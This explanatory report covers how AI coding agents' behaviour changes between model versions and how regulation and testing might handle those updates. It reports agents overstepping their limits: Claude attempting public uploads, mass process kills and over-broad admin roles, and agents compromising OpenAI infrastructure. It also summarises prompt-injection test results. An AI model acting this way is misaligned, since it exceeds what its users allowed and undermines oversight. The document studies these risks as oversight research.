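The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 came from changes Anthropic made to the software around the model, so pinning the model would not have protected anyone from them. People who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected. A Claude Code user who had set the effort to high would presumably have avoided the March reduction in effort, but not the lost reasoning or the new instruction.

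Effort labels also change meaning when the model is replaced, because Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model. In the company's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort did at least as well on coding as Opus 5 at high. Anthropic found that at higher effort Claude checked more of its work, but also "made more choices on its own". Under the same permission mode, higher effort could therefore prevent some harmful actions through more checking and cause others through greater initiative.

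To find out what an agent was running when something went wrong, a user needs a record of the model, the effort setting, the permission settings and the version of the surrounding program. Codex can export a log that covers all four, but OpenAI leaves the export off by default. Even with the log, a model name such as GPT-5-Codex may not identify which version of the model ran, because OpenAI said it would keep updating that model's snapshot.

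## How much does an agent's behaviour shift from one model version to the next?

In 2023, OpenAI let developers use dated snapshots of the models behind ChatGPT, so anyone could put the same questions to an old version and a new one. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks, including medical exam questions, writing code and two kinds of maths problem.

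In the best-known task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. In the other maths task, they counted "happy numbers" in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

| Correct answers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
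| Primes, told to answer yes or no | 59.6% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Happy numbers, told to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 got much worse at two maths tasks, while GPT-3.5 got better at both. GPT-4's decline seems to be mainly because it stopped showing its working. Its average answer when asked whether a number was prime shrank from 638 characters to four, although the prompt still included an instruction to reason step by step. The June version called almost every number composite, which is right half the time when half the numbers are prime.

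Results on the other tasks were also mixed. On one, where a simple agent had to combine several facts to answer a question, GPT-4 improved while GPT-3.5 declined.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. The study's first version had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In their view, it was equally bad at the task both times.

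The figures in the table come from the revised paper, which added composites, and 84 per cent is well above guessing. But Narayanan and Kapoor used a very different set of composites. They left out any number with a factor below 30, which excluded about 95 per cent of the composites in the range. In March, GPT-4 may have recognised easy composites, such as numbers ending in 5, and still guessed at the hard ones.

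Changed behaviour can be as serious as lost ability for someone who has given an agent permission to act. An agent that can still check a folder before deleting it, but no longer does, will delete the same files as one that never learned to check. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that such changes can break products built on a model.

### Losses hidden in a gain

Suppose the old version of a model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new one passes 850. The new version may pass 80 tasks that the old one failed and fail 30 that the old one passed. Researchers call those 30 negative flips. The negative flip rate is 3 per cent if they divide by all 1,000 tasks, or 3.75 per cent if they divide by the 800 that the old version passed. Papers differ on this, so their rates are not always comparable.

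Based on the two scores alone, the number of tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails could be anywhere from zero to 150, the total that the new version fails.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in updates to four families of small open models (Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma). A negative flip is a problem that the old version solved and the new version fails. Each of the five main updates produced 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 17 to 40 on MBPP, a set of 500 simpler problems.

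In one HumanEval problem, *n* cars drive in each direction, and the task is to count the collisions. Each car collides with all *n* cars coming the other way, so the answer is *n* × *n*. Qwen2.5 got this right, but its successor, Qwen3, answered *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the number of pairs in a single group of *n* cars.

Sheng and Lu found that an update broke some tasks that the old version had barely managed, but this weakness didn't explain all the new failures, and it explained fewer of them on harder tasks. They also tested several statistical warning signs, such as how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities, and none worked best for every task and update.

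### Was it the update or chance?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a version has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks, and a tester runs it twice. On average, 160 tasks will pass the first time and fail the second, and another 160 will do the reverse. The tester would then measure a negative flip rate of about 16 per cent without any update.

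A tester needs to know how often the old version gives different answers to the same question. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the updates from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 by asking each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. It then applied a method that psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed. The method divides the change in a question's success rate by the change that measurement error would typically produce, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96. In practice, a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten to count as changed.

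Qwen3 did reliably better than Qwen2.5 on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The overall score rose only from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Qwen3 did worse in law and better in physics, economics and psychology, while Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in the other three subjects. The paper gives conflicting totals, 426 and 591, for the number of questions on which Llama's results changed, so the Qwen figures are safer to rely on.

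Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to estimate how many losses could arise by chance, and found a limit of 299. Qwen's 254 losses were below that limit, but this probably doesn't show that they were noise, because the shuffling seems to have tested only whether losses outnumbered gains, which they did not. If each of the 560 changed questions had been equally likely to be a loss or a gain, there would have been 280 losses on average and no more than about 299 in 95 per cent of trials, which closely matches Cacioli's limit.

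The size of the changes is better evidence that they were real. On half of the questions where Qwen's score changed, the score moved by at least nine correct answers out of ten, far more than chance could explain. The smallest changes are doubtful, because if both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores on it still have about a 50 per cent chance of differing by two or more answers out of ten.

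Comparing one run per version is much less reliable than comparing ten. When Cacioli compared single runs of the two Llama versions with randomness turned off, the repeated runs did not confirm a quarter of the apparent changes, and the single runs missed 42 per cent of the reliable ones. Sheng and Lu also used single runs, so their counts probably include some noise and miss some real losses.

A tester could apply the same method to an agent by running both versions several times on each task, with the same files, tools, system prompt, effort and permission mode. If results differ more often between the versions than between repeated runs of either one, the update probably changed the agent's behaviour.

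Keeping the environment fixed is important when comparing model versions. *TimeWarp* (2026) tested web agents on different versions of the same websites, and their results flipped between success and failure when only the site had changed. Training a model on several versions of the sites lowered its flip rate from 0.753 to 0.638. If someone compares last spring's agent with today's on live websites, a difference in results may therefore come from a redesigned search page rather than from the new model.

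Testers need many more runs to measure changes in rare actions. As with crashes, they need about 25 events on the old version to detect a doubling. If an agent does something destructive in one session out of 500, that means about 12,500 sessions on each version. Testers would see more events if they used tasks that make the mistake more likely, but they would learn less about how often it happens in ordinary use.

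### Conduct under the same permissions

Both studies of small models used single questions with a right answer, so their flip rates don't translate directly into failure rates for agents. An agent can notice a failed test and correct its code, or it can spend an hour building on an early mistake. A success rate also doesn't measure how the agent did the work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions by Claude that the auto mode classifier stopped inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. When asked to set up read-only billing access, it chose a role with full administrative control.

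The first and third attempts might well have completed the task, and a benchmark that checked only the result would have passed them. To compare two versions on this kind of conduct, a developer would have to count how often each one goes beyond the task, destroys something or goes ahead when it should have asked.

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on business tasks and found that unintended outcomes became 89 per cent less frequent. This comes closer to measuring how much behaviour shifts between versions. But a single total, like a benchmark score, can hide opposite changes. For example, an agent might leak far fewer documents while deleting slightly more files.

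An agent that behaves well in business tasks may not behave well everywhere else it has access. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much the model can matter when the permissions are similar. The testers planted malicious instructions in material an agent would read during its work, such as a web page, and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times.

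| Model | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Bypass permissions | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, but the Claude models resisted nearly all attacks even without permission checks. In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of mode. The test compared models from different companies, not successive versions, and Anthropic published it to promote its own product. It also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before the results came out. Still, it shows that similar permissions can carry very different risks with different models.

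Manual approval may protect users less than they expect if a new version behaves worse. Anthropic also reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved commands while working on code. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

At those rates, if an update doubled the number of dangerous commands from 10 to 20 a month, the number getting past a human reviewer would rise from about nine to 17. With auto mode, it would rise from about one to two. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But people also became less watchful, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

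### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks agents' capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "50 per cent time horizon" as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. They put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

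Progress has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers could check.

The horizon, meaning the length of task an agent can complete, grows about threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, a user whose agent always runs the newest model could keep the same permission mode for a year and end up with an agent that can complete tasks about ten times as long.

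Those multiples are easier to measure than to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

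The exact lengths of the time horizons are also uncertain because METR has to estimate how long people take to do the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however he handled this uncertainty. But a consistent error in the estimates as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

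A time horizon also doesn't measure how the agent behaves during a task. A 20-hour task counts as a success if the result is right, even if the agent took a shortcut that its user would have forbidden.

### What users actually delegate

A permission mode and a capable model make long unsupervised work possible, but people may not ask for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only the longest stretches had grown much, with the longest one in a thousand rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These are running times, so they can't be compared directly with METR's figures, which measure how long a person would need to do the same task.

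The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that it came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. That is plausible, but users may take weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would also smooth out its effect.

Trust seems to build up over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users had probably worked with several models, so some of their trust came from watching versions they no longer used.

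Experienced users still supervised Claude, interrupting it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. That works well for a mistake that takes several minutes to develop, but not for a single command that deletes a folder.

Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. If a new version asked less often, it would make more of those choices itself, even if the permission mode stayed the same. Anthropic's figures cover all the models in use at the time, so they don't show whether this happened.

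Approval requests may not give users much control. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of requests for individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four prompts, each leading to around ten actions. Since Claude made most of the decisions about which commands to run and which files to change, a new model could alter much of what happened in a session even if the user's instructions stayed the same.

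Agents still need more help with real work than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. But according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

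Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An agent can improve greatly on average and still be unreliable at the particular job a user gives it.

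In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such internal figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. He calculated that benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks agents complete 80 per cent of the time were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. These multiples are rough because he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks, into METR's time horizons. But a gap that large would be hard to explain by conversion error alone, and real work often has unclear goals and no automatic way to check the answer.

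The work people give agents is also changing, which makes it harder to compare versions using data from ordinary use. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14 to 21 per cent. A mistake in the second kind of work is more likely to affect a live system. If harmful actions had become more common over those months, the cause could have been the newer models' behaviour or the riskier work.

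## How far does the comparison with cars hold, and which remedies carry over?

A Tesla owner whose car updates overnight and a programmer whose agent gets a new model both have to judge the new version by their experience with the old one. The cases differ more in who chooses the label, what the label controls, and what anyone can do about a bad version.

| Point of comparison | Automation feature in a car | AI agent |
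|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | Automation level: how the driver and the feature divide the driving | Permission mode: what the agent may do without asking |
| Who assigns it | The maker | The user or an administrator, from modes the developer defines |
| Where the software runs | In the car | The model usually on the provider's servers, the program around it often on the user's computer |
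| Whether the user can refuse or reverse a change | A Tesla owner can postpone an update but not go back | Some users can pin a model until the provider retires it |
| Whether anyone records the version in an incident | The maker reports it to NHTSA for certain crashes, but may ask to keep it confidential | The user needs a log, which Codex exports only if someone has switched that on |
| Who can order a remedy | NHTSA in the US, approval authorities elsewhere | Apparently nobody in the US; in the EU, regulators can enforce the AI Act where it applies |

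### The same label over different behaviour

An update can change how well a machine does its share of the work without changing its automation level or permission mode, because neither measures that. Autosteer was Level 2 before and after its recall, and a Claude Code user in auto mode stayed in auto mode when Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5.

In both cases, the company can also measure a change for the worse far better than any one user can, because it can compare records from all its customers. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could count how often two models delete something they shouldn't, which no single user sees often enough to count.

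### Where agents differ from cars

Driving is a narrower job than a coding agent's. On every trip, a car has to stay on the road, obey signals and avoid hitting things, so NHTSA could name four faulty behaviours in FSD Beta and test for them. A coding agent may correct a spelling mistake and later reconfigure a live database. Its developer can't list all its tasks in advance, and the harm from an action depends on the project. Deleting a folder, for example, hardly matters if there is a backup. A user can confine the agent to one folder and a few tools, much as a car feature can be limited to certain operating conditions, but many people want an agent because it can do nearly anything.

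An automation level is also only a description, so calling a feature Level 2 does not make anyone watch the road. A permission mode enforces some limits itself, through software outside the model. Codex's sandbox, for example, limits which files a command can change, whichever model is running. If the sandbox has no flaws, a new model that runs destructive commands can ruin the project but not the rest of the disk. The protection is weaker in Claude Code's auto mode, where another model screens the actions. The sandbox also does not prevent harmful actions that the permission mode allows.

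This separation lets developers make a kind of repair that carmakers seldom can. Anthropic could stop agents in auto mode from requesting a cloud provider's credentials by changing what the classifier blocks, without retraining the model that does the work. Tesla could limit FSD's speed offset in a similar way, but no simple limit would enable a car to judge a yellow light.

The human's role also differs. A driver using Level 2 automation has to correct a mistake while it is happening, often within a second or two. An agent's user may be able to approve an action beforehand or undo it afterwards, for example by restoring an earlier copy of a file. Some mistakes, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, can't be undone.

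Developers can repair an agent faster than carmakers can repair a fleet. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, whereas Tesla took until the end of March 2024 to install the Autosteer remedy in nine out of ten cars. But NHTSA can order a recall, and the US apparently has no equivalent for agents. Anthropic's accounts of its faults in 2025 and 2026 gave dates, causes and effects, much as a recall notice would, but the company decided whether to publish them and what to include.

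The EU has more formal power. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas of recent changes to the EU's AI Act, the AI Office will supervise most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Claude Code and Codex are both systems of this kind. The office can carry out inspections, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. But it can enforce only the duties in the Act, and few of the strictest ones would apply to an ordinary coding agent.

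### Levels of autonomy for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by the role of the user, much as J3016 defines its levels by the role of the driver:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any time.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
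- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its ability. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every step has little autonomy, while a simple one that runs calculations unattended all day has a lot. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these levels and cites J3016 as an example of how such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

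The levels don't match permission modes neatly. A Claude Code user in auto mode is roughly an approver. "Bypass permissions" is close to the observer level, except that the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent. Manual mode mixes several levels, because the agent leads the work but needs approval for most of what it does.

Feng and colleagues also proposed autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent never acts above the claimed level. The body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

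A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. Feng and colleagues write that changes to any of these can alter how the agent deals with its user and so invalidate the certificate. Their examples are adding a tool for manipulating a database and moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. They don't discuss replacing the model, but it is on their list of specifications, so a replacement would presumably require renewal. The developer would submit the updated agent and a new case, and could get a faster review if the update was minor. Feng and colleagues don't define "minor" or say who would decide whether an update qualifies. Under UN Regulation 156, carmakers make that decision themselves.

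A certificate would also miss much of the danger in a model change. A new model that consults its user as often as the old one but deletes more files between consultations still operates at the certified level.

A different problem is that the proposed test seems to contradict the claim that autonomy is separate from ability. A tester lets the agent work alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as an observer-level agent. Otherwise, the tester gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and the kind of help it needed determines the level. A better model would need less help, so switching to one could raise the measured level even if the developer had not changed how the agent consults its user. J3016 avoids this problem because a Level 2 feature stays at Level 2 however well it drives.

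### Should every new model mean a new approval?

Proposals from 2026 for handling updates to agents differ widely. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sets the strictest rule. It describes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a baseline from approved runs. Because the baseline comes from the old model, the monitor may raise false alarms after an update or, worse, miss real trouble. The paper therefore proposes suspending the agent as soon as the provider releases a new version, recording a new baseline, and reinstating the agent only after it passes validation. It allows no waiver for agents in its Tier 1 and Tier 2.

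Suspending the agent makes sense if the old model is no longer available. If the company can pin the old model, it can keep the agent running on that model while it tests the replacement, and suspension would achieve little.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that only some changes need full reauthorisation. It would compare what the agent is effectively allowed to do before and after a reevaluation, rather than go by the size of the change, since a small update might be a reason to cut the agent's authority and a large one might leave it unchanged. This saves less effort than it seems to, because someone has to reevaluate the new model before making the comparison, and that step is likely to take the most work.

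For robots and other AI systems with bodies, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation after changes to core behaviour or physical authority. By that standard, a new AI model would often need a renewed evaluation, because it is likely to change core behaviour.

The legal side is less developed. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes markets where agents hold contracts, leaves open whether an updated agent keeps its reputation score and obligations or counts as a new entity that needs fresh certification. Keeping the score would mislead customers, just as a crash rate that mixes old and new software would, but resetting it at each update would penalize developers for improving their agents.

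*Delegation Rights* (2026) would combine periodic reviews of certification standards with immediate action after events such as a newly found vulnerability. If a risk was disputed or fixable, a certified agent would get notice, a chance to correct the fault, and an appeal. That protects developers from arbitrary refusals, but a faulty agent might keep working during the appeal.

### Planned changes in medical software

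The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for medical software that manufacturers keep retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the agency authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without seeking another review.

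The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and the agency wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. The current edition (2025) keeps the same three parts. Neither edition is binding, but Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised such plans through all three of its review routes for devices.

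One of the FDA's hypothetical examples from 2024 is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within an agreed margin of the original's.

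The agency leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90 per cent and the margin three percentage points. The new version detects 895 of 1,000 real emergencies, or 89.5 per cent. Allowing for chance, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 87.5 per cent, still above the limit of 87, so it passes. If the manufacturer had tested only 200 emergencies and got the same 89.5 per cent, the true figure could be as low as about 85, and the version would fail. The rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, because an update fails if the test is too small to show that it is safe enough.

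If the update passes, the manufacturer revises the labelling, tells users and keeps a record. It needs no new review.

In the agency's second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, but the claim needs a new submission because the plan did not include prediction or a method for testing it. A planned change can also need a new submission. In another example, a manufacturer improves software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but the change requires a new review because the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

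A similar plan for an agent might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Coding agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model on more data | Replace the model, keeping the same tools and permission mode |
| Test | Measure false alarms and sensitivity by the agreed method | Run both models ten times on each of 500 tasks, including some that tempt the agent to exceed its instructions |
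| Limit | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | No significant loss of completed tasks, with harmful actions inside an agreed margin |
| What triggers a new review | A new claim, a different test method or a failed limit | A new tool, a looser default mode or a failed limit |

The patient monitor has one task, and doctors can establish what the correct output is. A general-purpose agent has no such task, and replacing its model with a successor is hardly a specific change, since it may alter everything the agent does. The approach would suit an agent that only processes invoices much better than one that does whatever its user asks.

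Even for a general agent, such a plan would require the developer to commit to a limit before seeing the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. But it would have caught GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 only if someone had thought to measure flattery.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act also allows for planned changes. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4) (European Commission, *Article 43*), a system modified in this way needs a new assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it.

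Some systems keep learning after they go on sale. The resulting changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may require reassessment.

Replacing the model inside a high-risk agent would probably require a new assessment if the change could make the system less accurate or robust. The exception for learning systems does not obviously apply, because the system is not adapting by itself when the provider swaps its model. The definition may still exempt a replacement that the provider planned and assessed at the start. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider does the assessment itself, so it would also be the first to judge whether a new model required another one.

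An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk. That category covers uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk.

The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the main requirements for these systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It replaces paragraph 3 of Article 43 but leaves paragraph 4, the rule on substantial modifications, unchanged. It does not postpone the section that contains Article 43, but there is little for a conformity assessment to check until the requirements apply.

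Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Suppose a company is selling a recruitment agent in November 2027. It may keep selling the same design after December without meeting the new requirements, but switching the agent to a new model could end the exemption. The company would therefore have a reason to keep the old model, even if a newer one treated applicants more fairly.

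### Pinning a version

A pinned model lets users test a replacement on their own work before they switch. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the model in industrial plants and recording its identifier with every decision, because cloud models may change without notice.

Users who pin a version to avoid bad updates also miss good ones. If owners could have pinned FSD Beta in January 2023, those who did would have kept all four behaviours covered by the recall.

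Developers can reduce this drawback by putting urgent protections outside the model, in the sandbox or the classifier, so that they also cover people on pinned versions. A provider would still need a way to withdraw a model that was itself dangerous. Otherwise, pinned versions should stay available long enough for customers to test the newer ones, although supporting several models at once costs the provider money.

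### Advance notice

A warning a few weeks before a model changes would let users pin the old version, run tests or tighten their permissions. Release notes published on the day of the change are too late for an unattended job that starts at 2 a.m.

Advance notice also delays fixes. If a fault causes harm in one session in 10,000 and people run a million sessions a day, each day of waiting allows 100 more harmful sessions, or 1,400 over two weeks. Announcing a security weakness before fixing it might also help attackers. An urgent fix should go out at once, with an explanation afterwards.

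Developers might call too many updates urgent, or decide that a change is too small to mention, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. A duty to announce every model change would be more reliable than one that depended on developers predicting how the model would behave, but it would produce more notices, and people would read fewer of them.

### Staged release

A developer can test a new model on a small random share of users first, as Tesla could with FSD. If users run a million sessions a day, a 1 per cent share provides 10,000. If the old model did something destructive in one session in 500, the developer could detect a doubling of that rate in little more than a day. Detecting a doubling of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would take 250,000 sessions, or 25 days.

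Few developers are likely to wait 25 days for each release, so staging works best against fairly common faults. Staging also depends on someone noticing the harm, and a user may not discover a deleted file for months. The first group takes a risk on behalf of everyone else, often without having agreed to it, and the last group waits longest for any improvement.

Of these measures, staged release carries over most directly from cars, because Tesla already does it. Agent developers have the added advantage that they can usually switch people back to the old model within a day or so.

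### Regression tests

The tutorial on industrial plants recommends replaying a set of recorded faults after every update. A separate program checks whether each proposed action is acceptable. This check is better than comparing the new model's wording with the old one's, since a model can describe the same action in many ways or describe a dangerous action in polite language. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that developers should not release an update "merely because" it raises average benchmark performance, since a higher average can hide new failures.

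Companies could build similar tests from their own agents' past work, but they would need good records. *Soei* (2026), a study of agents that write software, found that about one in four episodes in which an agent changed code ended without verification, even though a human was there at the end of each. A task makes a poor test for the new agent if nobody knows whether the old one got it right. The paper calls for records that show which agent, session and model produced each version of a file, and on whose instruction. Such records would also help after an incident, but storing them creates a risk because they can contain passwords or private data.

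Regression tests mostly find failures someone has thought of. They also become less useful if a developer tunes its models to pass them. Users can prevent this by keeping some tests private, but running an agent several times on hundreds of tasks takes money and staff that small companies may not have.

### Asking users to renew permissions

After a model change, an agent could return to a cautious mode until the user chose the looser one again. This would at least make users aware that the model they had come to trust has changed.

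*Anumati* (2026) describes renewed consent for a different purpose, an agent's acceptance of an online service's rules. Each consent record includes a code calculated from the agent's model name, tools and settings. A bank could require new consent after any change, while a less sensitive service might require it only after a new version. The same design could link a user's permissions to a particular model. But if the provider changed the model without changing its name, as OpenAI said it would do with GPT-5-Codex, the code would stay the same and nobody would get a prompt.

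The main drawback of asking for consent at every model change is consent fatigue, which appeared in Anthropic's study of people approving commands. These prompts would be much rarer than command approvals, but they would interrupt users who were trying to get something done, and most people would probably click through them.

Users could also hardly give a sensible answer to a prompt such as "Opus 5.5 has replaced Opus 5. Keep auto mode?" without knowing how the two models behave. The prompt would be more useful if it gave both models' results on the same tests, such as how often each went beyond its instructions, and if it appeared only to people in the looser modes.

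Unattended jobs need a different rule, because nobody is there to answer. Stopping them might halt a company's overnight backups, while letting them continue would let an unfamiliar model act with the least supervision. It would be better to keep the current model until an administrator has tested and approved the replacement.
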